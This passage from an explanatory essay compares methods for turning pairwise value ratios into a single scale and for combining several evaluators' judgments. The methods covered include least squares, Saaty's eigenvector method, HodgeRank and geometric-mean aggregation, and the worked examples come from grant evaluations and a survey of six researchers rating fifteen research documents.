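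The Wilson Center comes out slightly ahead of Berkeley because the evaluator rated Ought equal to the Wilson Center but well above Berkeley. This outweighed the comparisons with Stanford, which favored Berkeley. The evaluator had no preference between the Wilson Center and Berkeley when comparing them directly.

This lead is much smaller than the noise in the answers. Ten answers determine four ratios, which leaves six for estimating the error. The typical error is a factor of about 1.7 per answer. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio of any two grants extends by a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. The fellowship is clearly at the top and Stanford at the bottom, but the order of the other three is uncertain. Stock answers make the errors less independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

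Least squares can also give more weight to answers the evaluator was sure of. Sempere mentions that asking for distributions could reveal which items are easier to compare. A standard weighting method divides each squared error by σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's range in logarithms. With Stanford at 1, this makes Berkeley worth 5.9, the Wilson Center 3.4, Ought 6.6 and the fellowship about 860. Berkeley overtakes the Wilson Center because the evaluator gave a narrow range, "5 to 10", for Berkeley relative to Stanford.

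#### All nine grants

The method also works when some pairs are missing, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every grant to every other. The row shortcut no longer applies, but solving eight linear equations takes a computer a fraction of a second. With equal weights and all 20 medians, the values are:

| Grant | Value, Stanford = 1 | Place in the app's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 8,165 | 2 |
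| Scholarships | 1,278 | 1 |
| Fellowship | 1,166 | 3 |
| AI Impacts | 283 | 4 |
| MIRI | 26 | 6 |
| Ought | 7.5 | 5 |
| Wilson Center | 4.0 | 8 |
| Berkeley | 2.9 | 7 |
| Stanford | 1 | 9 |

Three pairs of neighbouring grants swap places compared with the app's ranking, which had ordered each pair by taking the mean of a very wide range. The Oxford grant is now worth 29 times as much as AI Impacts, down from 141 times under path averaging, because least squares also uses the routes through Ought and the scholarships. The scholarships and the fellowship are nearly tied, and the evaluator never compared them directly, so they would be a good pair to ask about next.

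Least squares is a form of linear regression, so an analyst can estimate the uncertainty with standard statistical tools. The statistician Jonas Moss did this when he reanalysed QURI's data on research documents. Because least squares squares the errors, one extreme answer can have a large effect. Minimising the absolute errors instead would reduce that effect.

### Saaty's eigenvector method

In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed another way to get a scale from ratios. It is part of his analytic hierarchy process, a method for choosing between options on several criteria. Evaluators usually rate every pair from 1 (equal) to 9 (vastly better), and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal.

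If the answers are consistent, then r_ij × v_j = v_i for every pair. Adding this up over all n items gives Σ_j r_ij v_j = n × v_i. With inconsistent answers no set of values satisfies this exactly, so Saaty replaced n with a number λ and looked for values that satisfy

Σ_j r_ij v_j = λ × v_i for every i.

The solution with the largest λ is the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. That λ equals n when the answers are consistent and is larger otherwise, so Saaty used the excess to measure inconsistency:

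- consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)
- consistency ratio = consistency index / average index for random answers

Saaty's averages for random answers are 0.90 for four items and 1.12 for five. By convention, a consistency ratio below 0.10 is acceptable.

For the five grants above, the eigenvector gives Berkeley 3.7, the Wilson Center 3.8, Ought 6.0 and the fellowship about 1,130, almost the same values as least squares. λ is 5.36, so the consistency ratio is 0.08, which is under the limit of 0.1. The file also has comparisons for all six pairs among Ought, AI Impacts, the fellowship and Oxford. For those four grants, λ is about 5.9 and the consistency ratio is about 0.7, seven times the limit. This evaluator was much less consistent about the grants near the top, where a funder would care most about the ratios.

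The limit of 0.10 is only a rough guide here because Saaty drew his random answers from the 1 to 9 scale, and an evaluator who can answer 1,000 can be far more inconsistent. The 1 to 9 scale would not suit these grants, since it would reduce every ratio above 9 to 9.

#### Rank reversal

The best-known objection to the analytic hierarchy process is rank reversal, in which adding or removing an option changes the order of the others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this can happen even when every judgment is consistent. It happens because the process rescales the values on each criterion to sum to 1 before combining them across criteria.

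Suppose a funder gives equal weight to research and training. Grant B is worth four times as much as A for research, and A is worth three times as much as B for training. A's share of the total value is 0.2 for research and 0.75 for training, which average 0.475, so B is ahead with 0.525. The funder then adds grant C, which is identical to B. A's shares become 1/9 and 3/5, averaging 0.356, while B's become 4/9 and 1/5, averaging 0.322. A is now ahead of B, although the funder's judgments comparing the two have not changed.

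Defenders of the process had two main replies. One was that the reversal can be legitimate, because an option may be worth less when it is no longer unusual. The other was to rescale so that the best option on each criterion scores 1. B would then score 1 on the first criterion and 1/3 on the second, and A would score 1/4 and 1, so B would stay ahead however many copies the funder added. The second reply is better for grants, because if two similar grants are worth less together, the evaluator should say so directly rather than leave it to a rescaling rule.

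QURI asked for overall value rather than scores on separate criteria, so this version of the problem doesn't arise in its experiments. A milder version affects any method that averages inconsistent answers, including least squares. Without Ought, the row geometric means would put Berkeley at 4.2 and the Wilson Center at 3.4, but with Ought included, the Wilson Center leads 4.0 to 3.7. This kind of reversal happens only when the answers conflict, and it is easier to defend because the comparisons with Ought are evidence about the other two grants.

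With four or more items and inconsistent answers, the eigenvector can also produce an order that isn't the exact reverse of the original when the question becomes how many times *less* valuable each item is. Row geometric means avoid this problem because inverting every ratio inverts every value.

### HodgeRank and the cyclic remainder

HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye published in 2011, lets evaluators examine the contradictions between judgments as well as average them out. It splits the logarithms of the stated ratios into a part that fits a single scale and a cyclic remainder. With equal weights, the first part is the least squares solution and the remainder is its errors.

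The remainder is called cyclic because it consists of loops. In a consistent set of answers, multiplying the ratios around any loop of grants gives 1. For the loop from Ought to the fellowship to Oxford and back to Ought, this evaluator's ratios multiply to 316 × 31.6 / 316, or about 32. HodgeRank also separates contradictions within groups of three from those that appear only in longer loops. In this file, the comparisons divide every longer loop into groups of three, so no contradictions appear only in longer loops.

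The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original logarithms, so the remainder's share of that total is a simple measure of fit. The share is 1.1% for the five grants and 4.6% for all nine. These percentages make the fit look better than it is, because a few huge gaps between grants dominate the total. Dropping the fellowship from the five raises the share to 9.6%, although the evaluator's other answers haven't changed. The typical error per answer, a factor of 1.7 for the five grants and about 2.7 for all nine, is more informative.

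The analyst can also use large loops to decide which answers to ask about again. The tenfold discrepancy among AI Impacts, the fellowship and Oxford may have arisen because the evaluator judged different things in different comparisons. The evaluator wrote that the fellows had produced more relevant research than AI Impacts, but that Oxford's grant seemed more counterfactual than the fellowship's. The fellowship may therefore have received full credit for its research in the first comparison and only partial credit in the second. Averaging cannot correct this, but the evaluator could by applying the same definition of value to all three pairs.

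### Comparing within groups first

Sempere's second method for the 2018 grants was a hierarchical tree. An evaluator first compares similar grants with each other, and then compares the groups. Sempere used one year of work by Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who also gave money to Ought, as the reference item for the whole tree. There were five groups:

- abstract alignment research, with the scholarships and MIRI
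- alignment research closer to current machine learning, with Ought and Stanford
- AI governance, with Oxford
- grants meant to gain influence, with Berkeley, the fellowship and the Wilson Center
- grants meant to clarify strategic questions, with AI Impacts

Each group had one reference grant. The evaluator compared the group's other grants with it, and compared it with the year of Christiano's work. If an evaluator values Ought at 0.2 years and Stanford at half as much as Ought, Stanford is worth 0.1 years. If the same evaluator values Berkeley at 0.5 years and the Wilson Center at twice as much as Berkeley, the Wilson Center is worth 1 year, or ten times as much as Stanford.

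With the tree, participants make the easier comparisons first, since two policy grants or two research grants have more in common than a policy grant and a research grant. The tree also needs only nine judgments for nine grants, but one participant still found it painful to fill in.

A tree's weakness is that only one chain of judgments connects any two grants. The Wilson Center's ratio to Stanford comes from the four judgments above, and the evaluator never gives a second answer that could contradict it. The results are therefore consistent even when the judgments are poor. A mistake about Berkeley's value in years would shift the fellowship and the Wilson Center by the same factor, and nothing in the tree would reveal it. The only check is to use another method as well. For many grants, the same participant's 90% intervals from the app and the tree didn't overlap.

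Errors also accumulate along the chain. If four judgments each have a lognormal range spanning one order of magnitude, and their errors are independent, the combined range spans two orders of magnitude.

The table shows how many comparisons each approach needs. The last column counts the comparisons beyond the minimum needed to connect all the items. Each extra comparison creates one independent loop, which gives one chance to detect a contradiction.

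| Approach | Comparisons for n grants | 9 grants | 30 grants | 100 grants | Spare comparisons for 9 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing everything with one of the grants | n − 1 | 8 | 29 | 99 | 0 |
| Tree with an outside reference item | n | 9 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Merge sort, at most | roughly n log₂ n | 21 | 119 | 573 | 13 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 36 | 435 | 4,950 | 28 |

Saaty's original method requires comparing every pair, which is impractical for 100 grants. Least squares and HodgeRank accept any set of comparisons that connects all the grants, although HodgeRank can detect inconsistency only if the comparisons form loops.

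For large numbers of grants, Sempere suggests sorting them into buckets, applying relative values within each bucket, and then comparing the best grants from each. He expects the time needed to grow roughly in proportion to the number of grants. An evaluator could test for consistency by adding a few direct comparisons between ordinary grants in different buckets. With 100 grants, 20 extra comparisons would provide 20 independent checks, and the total number of comparisons would still be about a fifth of the maximum for merge sort.

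## Combining the scales of several evaluators

When several evaluators have each produced a scale, a funder needs a rule for combining the scales into one. The choice of rule hardly matters if the evaluators agree, but it can determine which grant ranks first if they disagree. For example, the ranking could depend on the rule if two evaluators say that grant A is worth twice as much as grant B and a third says that B is worth 100 times as much as A.

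| Rule | Result | Dissenter's ratio of B to A that would put B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of B/A | B is worth 33.7 times A | above 2 |
| Geometric mean | B is worth 2.9 times A | above 4 |
| Average share of 100 | B leads by 55 to 45 | above 5 |
| Arithmetic mean of A/B | A is worth 1.34 times B | no ratio is enough |
| Median | A is worth 2 times B | no ratio is enough |
| Standardised logarithms | A leads by 0.33 to −0.33 | no ratio is enough |
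| Mixture | 2/3 chance that A is worth twice B, 1/3 chance that B is worth 100 times A | depends on how the analyst summarises it |

Suppose two evaluators say grant B is worth half as much as grant A, and a third says it is worth 100 times as much. The arithmetic mean of B/A is (0.5 + 0.5 + 100)/3, or 33.7, and nearly all of it comes from the third evaluator. The mean of A/B is (2 + 2 + 0.01)/3, or 1.34, and the third evaluator's answer adds almost nothing to the sum. As in the two-envelope problem, either mean can be right if the evaluators agree on the value of the grant in its denominator.

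The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the ratios, with the same weight for all three evaluators. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 100 is 6.6 times as far from equality as a ratio of 2, so one evaluator who gives a ratio of 100 outweighs two who give a ratio of 2 in the opposite direction.

When three evaluators' answers are combined by taking the median, only the middle answer counts. If two of them answer below 3, the third could say 3 or 3 million without changing the result. This protects well against typing errors and exaggeration, but it also means that an evaluator who has noticed something important can't outvote two who missed it.

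Shares of 100 give every evaluator the same number of points to distribute. The first two evaluators each give A 66.7 points and the dissenter gives it 1, for an average of 44.8. If the dissenter's ratio rose from 100 to a million, A's average would fall only to 44.4, so extreme answers have a limited effect. However, an evaluator who gives 90 points to one grant has only 10 left for the others, and so has little influence on how those rank.

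*Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei, 2023) argues against ever taking the arithmetic mean of shares. The paper treats shares as compositional data, meaning that only the ratios between them carry information, so it recommends averaging the logarithms of those ratios. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each grant's shares and rescaling the results to sum to 100. Here it gives B 74.5 points and A 25.5, the same ratio of 2.9 as before. Mohammadi and colleagues believe this settles a long debate, but it does so only if the totals carry no information. As with the envelopes, the average share of 55 to 45 is correct if the total value is the same whichever evaluator is right.

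A mixture here gives each evaluator's answer a probability of one third. The analyst still has to choose a summary statistic, and the mean again depends on which grant is in the numerator of the ratio. Sempere turned to mixtures because they can handle negative values, although he found that they required a fair amount of computation.

A mixture also shows that the evaluators disagree. Suppose the first two evaluators had said that A is worth 1 to 4 times as much as B, and the dissenter had said 0.001 to 0.1 times. The mixture's 90% interval is about 0.002 to 3.7, with only about 5% of the probability between 0.1 and 1. Taking the geometric mean of independent draws from the three distributions instead gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.79, which looks precise but lies almost entirely in the gap between the two opinions.

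### Why theorists prefer the geometric mean

János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved in 1983 that only the geometric mean satisfies four conditions for combining ratios. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, states them roughly as follows:

- Separability: each evaluator's answer has its own influence, which doesn't depend on the other answers.
- Unanimity: if everyone gives the same ratio, that ratio is the result.
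- Homogeneity: if every evaluator's ratio doubles, the result doubles.
- Reciprocity: if every ratio is inverted, the result is inverted.

The first three conditions allow the geometric mean and a family of power means. For n evaluators with ratios r₁ to r_n, the power mean is

M_p = ((r₁^p + … + r_n^p)/n)^(1/p).

The power mean M_p is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Inverting all the ratios changes M_p into 1/M_−p, so reciprocity requires M_p and M_−p to be equal. But M_p increases with p whenever the evaluators disagree, so the two are equal only at p = 0. In the example, M₁ for B/A is 33.7 and M_−1 is 0.75, so the arithmetic mean puts B ahead when the ratios are written as B/A and A ahead when they are written as A/B.

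The median of an odd number of answers satisfies unanimity, homogeneity and reciprocity. It fails separability, because whether an evaluator's answer matters depends on where the others lie. Someone who wants to limit the influence of outliers has no reason to accept separability. In *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, Csató (2017) makes a similar concession about a related theorem: the geometric mean is the only choice for those who accept the axioms, but the axioms are open to question.

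There is a more practical objection to medians. Suppose three evaluators value three grants as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluator 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Although each evaluator is consistent, the median ratios make A worth twice B, B worth twice C, and C worth twice A, so they don't produce a ranking. Taking the median of each grant's value relative to a reference item removes the cycle, but the winner depends on the reference item. B comes first if the reference item is C, and C comes first if it is A. The geometric means are all 2, a three-way tie, which seems right given how symmetrical the opinions are. Sempere calls medians "a pretty terrible aggregation method" in a footnote to the grants experiment, but doesn't explain why.

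### Evaluators who use a wider range of numbers

The geometric mean gives more influence to evaluators who use larger ratios. In the next example, two evaluators with narrow scales agree, and a third with a wide scale ranks the grants in the opposite order.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two narrow scales | 4 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Wide scale | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | C, B, A |
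| Geometric mean | 2.5 | 7.4 | 21.5 | C, B, A |
| Average share of 100 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 42.5 | C, A, B |
| Average standardised logarithm | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 | A, B, C |

When one evaluator's scale is much wider than another's, the geometric mean can reproduce the order of the wider scale. In Sempere's survey of research documents, one researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and another's 12.6. If two such scales were unrelated, and their spreads were proportional to their ranges, the wider one would account for 86% of the variance in the average logarithm.

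Standardising removes this advantage. For each evaluator, the analyst takes the logarithm of every value, subtracts that evaluator's mean logarithm and divides by the standard deviation of the logarithms. The resulting z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every evaluator. A reader suggested z-scores to Sempere to give each researcher the same weight. Sempere replied that he was already dividing each researcher's values by their total, which he considered more adequate.

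The reader's formula standardised the values themselves, which works badly when they span several orders of magnitude. Values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would become −0.66, −0.64, −0.42 and 1.72, so the bottom two would nearly tie despite a tenfold difference. Standardising the logarithms instead gives four evenly spaced scores, from −1.34 to 1.34.

Standardised logarithms lose the size of the differences between grants. An evaluator who thinks three grants are worth 1, 1.1 and 1.21 gets exactly the same scores as one who thinks they are worth 1, 100 and 10,000. With only two grants, the scores are always 1 and −1, so averaging them amounts to a majority vote. To get ratios back, the analyst must choose a common spread. If one standard deviation stands for a factor of 10, grants that are one point apart differ tenfold, but if it stands for a factor of 100, they differ a hundredfold. The analyst's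 choice could therefore decide whether a funder picks one highly rated grant or several lower-rated ones.

The scores also depend on which other grants are on the list. Suppose one evaluator thinks A is worth 10 times B, and another thinks B is worth 10 times A, so the two grants tie. The funder then adds grant C. The first evaluator thinks C is worth a ten-thousandth of B, and the second thinks it is worth the same as A. The first evaluator's standard deviation is now much larger, which shrinks their gap between A and B from 2 points to 0.46. The second evaluator's gap grows slightly, to 2.1. B is now well ahead, although neither evaluator has changed their mind about A or B.

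Whether to equalise the evaluators' ranges depends on why they differ. A wide range can reflect knowledge. One commenter on Sempere's survey defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about advanced AI. The commenter estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Equalising the ranges would discard that reasoning. Another reader cited an essay arguing that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and probably by less than 5 times within a field. If the essay is right, and grants are like charities, most very wide ranges are mistakes.

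An evaluator's range may also reflect only a habit of using numbers, since one person says "a thousand times better" where another says "ten times". To check this, the analyst can ask the evaluators to break their largest ratios into factors, as the commenter did. The analyst could also ask everybody for ratios with known answers, such as the relative readership of two documents, and see who consistently overshoots.

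The same issue weakens Saaty's argument that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem does not apply to ratio judgments because they include the strength of each preference. The theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions: it must always produce a group order, follow unanimous preferences, order any two options without regard to the others, and not let one person alone decide the result. The geometric mean of ratio judgments does meet these conditions, but it assumes that one evaluator's "ten times" means the same as another's. Standardising drops that assumption but breaks the condition about irrelevant options, as grant C showed.

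### Pooling judgments or pooling scales

An analyst can pool the evaluators' judgments before calculating a scale, or calculate a scale for each evaluator and then pool the scales. In the first method, the analyst takes the geometric mean of all the evaluators' ratios for each pair of grants and calculates a single scale from those means. In the literature on the analytic hierarchy process, this method is called aggregation of individual judgments (AIJ), and the second is called aggregation of individual priorities (AIP).

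*My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that if every evaluator has compared every pair of grants, logarithmic least squares gives the same scale whether the analyst averages over pairs or over evaluators first. This is because the logarithm of each grant's value is then an average of the logarithms in its row of the comparison matrix.

The eigenvector method can rank one option first for every evaluator but a different option first for the group. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give an example with two evaluators and five options. Option 1 has the highest eigenvector value for both evaluators, at 23.06 against 22.43 for option 2. When the analyst pools their judgments first, option 2 leads with 23.12 against 22.69 for option 1. The differences are small, but it is hard to justify a group choice that contradicts the choice both members made.

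Even with least squares, pooling evaluators' scales and pooling their answers can give different results when the evaluators have compared different pairs. Different pairs are likely in QURI's app because merge sort chooses each question from the earlier answers. Suppose one evaluator says that A is worth 4 times B and that B equals C, while another says that A equals B and that A equals C. Pooling their scales gives A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1. Putting all four answers into one least squares calculation gives A = 1.74, B = 1 and C = 1.32, which places C above B even though both evaluators' scales make them equal. It is therefore better to pool the scales, provided each evaluator has made enough comparisons to have a complete one.

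Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, say that whether to pool evaluators' judgments or their scales depends on the kind of group. If the members set aside their own preferences for the good of an organisation, the group acts like a new individual, and the analyst should pool their judgments. If they act in their own right, perhaps with different values, the analyst should pool their scales. The 1998 journal version keeps this distinction.

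The distinction matters for the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does. Forman and Peniwati show how pooling judgments can violate this principle when a decision has several criteria. Their example has three people, two options and three equally important criteria. On the first criterion, two people prefer the second option by 2 to 1 and the third person prefers the first option by 99 to 1, so the geometric mean favours the first option by 2.91 to 1. The second criterion is similar, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, everyone prefers the second option by 9 to 1.

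If the second criterion has the same numbers as the first, the pooled judgments give the first option 53% of the value, even though each person's own answers give it less than half (26%, 47% and 47%). The two extreme judgments come from different people, and each strongly affects the pooled ratio for its criterion. Each has a more limited effect on the scale of the person who made it, where it can't raise the first option's share of that criterion above 100%.

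In *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, Van den Honert and Lootsma attribute the violation to the way the model represents the group's decision, and propose a procedure based on geometric means that avoids it. For grants with a single overall value, the problem doesn't arise when the analyst pools scales by geometric mean, because if every evaluator values grant A above grant B, A's geometric mean is also higher.

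### Weighting by expertise

A funder may trust some evaluators more than others. The weighted geometric mean raises each ratio to the power of that evaluator's weight before multiplying:

r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × r_n^w_n, where the weights sum to 1.

Saaty reports that Aczél and Claudi Alsina extended the 1983 theorem to evaluators who can have different amounts of influence. The weighted geometric mean is then the only method that satisfies the other conditions.

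Modest differences in weight between evaluators may not change the ranking much. In the example with the dissenter, A takes the lead only if the dissenter's weight falls below 13%. That means the funder would have to trust each of the other two evaluators at least 3.3 times as much as the dissenter.

It is also unclear who should set the weights. Saaty proposes scoring the evaluators on factors such as expertise, experience and past performance. As Forman and Peniwati point out, somebody then has to judge the evaluators, and if the evaluators judge one another, those judgments need weights too. R. Ramanathan and L. S. Ganesh suggested a solution in 1994. Each evaluator divides a total weight of 1 among all the evaluators, and the analyst looks for weights that equal the weighted average of these ratings when used as the weights in that average. This means solving w = Mw, where w is the list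 of weights and each column of M contains one evaluator's ratings.

Having evaluators weight one another assumes that people who are good at judging grants are equally good at judging evaluators, which Forman and Peniwati doubt is generally true. It is also easy to exploit if people can rate themselves. Suppose two evaluators each give a colleague 20% of the weight, and the colleague claims 80%. If each rating counts in proportion to the rater's own final weight, the colleague's final weight x satisfies x = 0.2(1 − x) + 0.8x, so x is 50%.

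Mohammadi and colleagues instead compute the weights from the evaluators' scales, using an adaptive weighted geometric mean that gives less weight to evaluators whose scales are far from the majority's. This reduces the damage from careless answers, but it can also reduce the weight of the best-informed person, for example when the dissenter is the only one who has read the research that A paid for. Past accuracy would be a better basis for weights, but the true values of these grants are unknown, so evaluators have no track record on them. Equal weights are a sensible default unless someone clearly knows more about a particular grant.

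### When to report the disagreement instead

None of the three evaluators in the opening example believes that B is worth 2.9 times as much as A. Saaty and Vargas, in *Dispersion Of Group Judgments*, argue that the geometric mean shouldn't represent a group whose answers are too far apart. They express each answer's distance from the geometric mean as a factor of at least 1, and define the group's dispersion as the geometric mean of those factors. The group passes if random answers would have a dispersion that small less than 5% of the time. Otherwise it should discuss the comparison further or split into subgroups.

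In the example, the dispersion is a factor of 10.5. For random answers between 1/9 and 9, it averages about 2.8 in large groups. An analyst who allows ratios of 100 or more would need to recalculate that benchmark, because random answers on a wider scale are further apart. The test is also lenient, since a group can agree more closely than chance would predict and still disagree about which grant is better.

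A funder's next step depends on the cause of the disagreement. Mohammadi and colleagues list three causes: missing information, different values and misunderstanding. Misunderstandings are the simplest to deal with. If the dissenter estimated value per dollar while the others estimated total value, the analyst should correct the question and ask again.

If the disagreement is about facts, the funder can ask what would change the dissenter's mind. A commenter on Sempere's survey expected most large disagreements to come down to a difference in values or to some crucial fact, such as how many buyers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* read it. Suppose the dissenter agrees that A's research is worth twice as much as B's, but sees only a 0.5% chance that A's researchers needed the grant. The other two evaluators are certain that they did. The dissenter's ratio is 2 × 0.005, or 0.01, so this one fact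 explains the whole disagreement. The funder could ask the researchers what other money they had.

If the funder can't find out whether grant A was needed, it can average the evaluators' probabilities. If it trusts the three evaluators equally, the chance that A was needed is about 67%, which makes A worth 1.34 times as much as B in expectation. This is the arithmetic mean of A/B, which is appropriate here because the evaluators disagree only about A. If they disagreed only about how much B achieved, the right figure would be the arithmetic mean of B/A, and B would be worth 33.7 times as much as A. The geometric mean gives neither answer, but it is a reasonable default when the funder doesn't know where the disagreement comes from.

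An average of values is harder to interpret. Suppose the dissenter accepts the same facts but gives much more weight to people alive in the distant future, whom B helps more. No investigation will show that 2.9 is the correct ratio, and averaging would hide the disagreement that the funder has to decide how to handle. The funder needs the separate scales to adopt one view, divide the money between the views, or look for grants that do well on everybody's scale. Sempere lists identifying disagreements as one possible use of relative estimates, and for that purpose the analyst should keep each evaluator's answers and written reasons even after publishing a combined ranking.

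## An experiment with fifteen research documents

In March 2022, Sempere published the results of a survey in which six researchers used his app to compare 15 research documents. Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen each spent one to two hours on it. All six worked in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

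The documents ranged from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The researchers gave single numbers, such as "10 times" or "0.01 times". The reference item was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures stop working once people optimise for them. Sempere chose it because it was very good but not unattainably so, and its value was near the middle of the list.

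### The plan for a shared unit

Sempere hoped the survey would produce a unit of research value. He expected the researchers' estimates to be consistent, so that their combined scale could serve as a best guess at the truth. Forecasters could then predict how valuable this trusted group would find a new project, and a funder could pay for it accordingly.

Sempere had already tried a unit of his own. In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work* (2020), he rated Gooen's forum posts in "Quality Adjusted Research Papers" and placed some well-known works on the same scale to show what the unit meant. The table converts his figures so that the Goodhart paper has a value of 1.

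| Example | Value, Goodhart paper = 1 |
|---|---|
| A particularly thoughtful comment on a blog post | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A particularly good blog post, on coal seam fires | 0.1 |
| *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* | 1 |
| *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a particularly valuable paper | 10 |
| The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda | 100 to 1,000 |
| *Superintelligence* or *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 1,000 to 10,000 or more |
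| Shannon's paper | 10,000 or more |

Sempere said he would probably trade each example for ten of the kind before it. He found the work easier with a unit, because he could move up and down in tenfold steps instead of comparing a blog post directly with a foundational paper. But he called the unit arbitrary and ad hoc, and it depended on one person's intuitions.

The 2022 answers were so inconsistent that he gave up the plan. He now doubted that any one researcher's opinion, or the average of all six, was a good estimate. He preferred to improve the methods for eliciting and combining judgments before building a forecasting system on them.

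### Similar orders, different ratios

The researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders. Sempere names a few exceptions:

- Zhang ranked *What are some low-information priors that you find useful*, which he had written himself, well above where the others put it. Yagudin thought it had hardly any value.
- Zhang was at the lower end of the group on another of his own pieces, *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*.
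- Moorhouse valued a database of organisations working on existential risk and the long-term future more highly than the others did.
- The group disagreed significantly about *Reversals in Psychology*.

The researchers were almost certain to agree somewhat on the order, because the documents differed so much in value. Suppose a researcher's typical error in comparing two documents is a factor of 3. If one document is really worth 100 times as much as the other, the researcher will almost never put them in the wrong order. If it is worth 3.5 times as much, the researcher will get the order wrong about 13% of the time. A funder choosing among grants of similar value therefore can't expect as much agreement as Sempere found.

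The researchers differed by orders of magnitude on the ratio between the most and least valuable documents. Moorhouse estimated that his top document was worth about 130,000 times as much as his bottom one, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Leech's range was 12.6 orders, or about 4 trillion times. The average across all six researchers was 7.6 orders, and the other four averaged about 7.

A modest difference in how people answer each question could produce much of this gap. Fifteen documents have 14 steps between neighbours. If we spread each range evenly over those steps, Moorhouse valued each document at 2.3 times the one below it, and Leech at 7.9 times. Over 14 steps, that difference multiplies to a factor of about 30 million.

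Sempere measured disagreement about each document with a coefficient of variation, here the standard deviation of the researchers' values divided by their geometric mean. Multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't change the coefficient, so 1, 2 and 3 give the same result as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. However, a high outlier raises it much more than an equally extreme low one. If five researchers value a document at 1 and the sixth at 1,000, the coefficient is about 118. If the sixth values it at 0.001 instead, the coefficient is about 1.2, although the sixth researcher differs from the others by the same factor. The standard deviation of the logarithms would be equal in both cases.

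The reference item also hides some disagreement. The Goodhart paper's coefficient is always zero, because its value is 1 for everyone. If one researcher thinks much less of that paper than the others do, the disagreement shows up as higher values for the other 14 documents. Sempere suggested using several reference points, which would give every document a measure of disagreement.

### Contradictions within one person

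The researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin valued document M at 2 times L, L at 100 times K, and K at 2 times J, which makes M worth 400 times J. When he compared M and J directly, he valued M at 33 times J.

Leech was generally consistent because he made a particular effort to be. Even so, the ratio between two of his documents was 10 by one calculation and 50,000 (10,000 × 1 × 5) by another. The choice between those figures could change his total range by up to 3.7 orders of magnitude, about half the difference between him and Moorhouse.

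Some contradictions may have survived because participants had to edit the app's data file by hand to change an earlier answer. Sempere's list of remaining improvements included a better way to revise answers and a measure of each participant's inconsistency.

#### A regression model of the answers

Jonas Moss's reanalysis of October 2022 provides such a measure. Moss added an explicit model of the errors to logarithmic least squares. Ryan Carey, a reader of Sempere's post, had suggested much the same fit the day after it appeared. For one researcher, the model is

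ln r_ij = x_i − x_j + ε_ij,

where r_ij is a stated ratio and the x values are the logarithms of the documents' values, as before, and ε_ij is a random error with standard deviation σ. A researcher who never contradicts themselves has a σ of zero. A larger σ means more inconsistency, and wider intervals around the fitted values.

In Yagudin's four answers about J, K, L and M, for example, the chain and the direct answer differ by a factor of 12. The regression spreads this difference evenly over the four answers, changing each by a factor of 1.9, and gives a value for M about 62 times that of J. The estimated σ corresponds to a factor of 3.5 per answer. If that estimate were right, the 90% interval for the ratio of M to J would be about 10 to 370.

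Four answers are far too few to establish σ, because only one is left over for estimating the error. Sempere also picked this example because it was inconsistent, so it probably exaggerates Yagudin's usual error. A fair estimate has to use all of his comparisons.

The intervals from this model describe only how precisely the answers determine a researcher's own scale, so a perfectly consistent researcher could still be wrong about the value of every document.

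### Why the answers varied

Sempere considered two interpretations of the results. Each researcher might know something about the value of research but report it with noise, in which case averaging their estimates brings the group closer to the truth. Or the exercise might be "garbage in, garbage out".

Suppose each researcher's value for a document is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of six such values is typically wrong by a factor of only 2.6. But these researchers belonged to the same movement, and Sempere chose them because he held them in high regard, so they probably shared some mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors (measured in logarithms) were common to all six, the geometric mean would typically be wrong by a factor of 5.8, and adding more researchers like them could never bring that below 5.1.

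Sempere also suggested that people in EA have relatively undeveloped opinions about how valuable different projects are. The time limit makes this plausible. Sorting 15 documents by merge sort takes up to 45 comparisons, so a researcher who needed all of them had 1.3 to 2.7 minutes for each. Sempere thought more time would probably have made the answers more consistent, and Leech's extra care seems to support this. But more time might not have made the researchers agree, since Leech, who worked hardest at consistency, also had the widest range.

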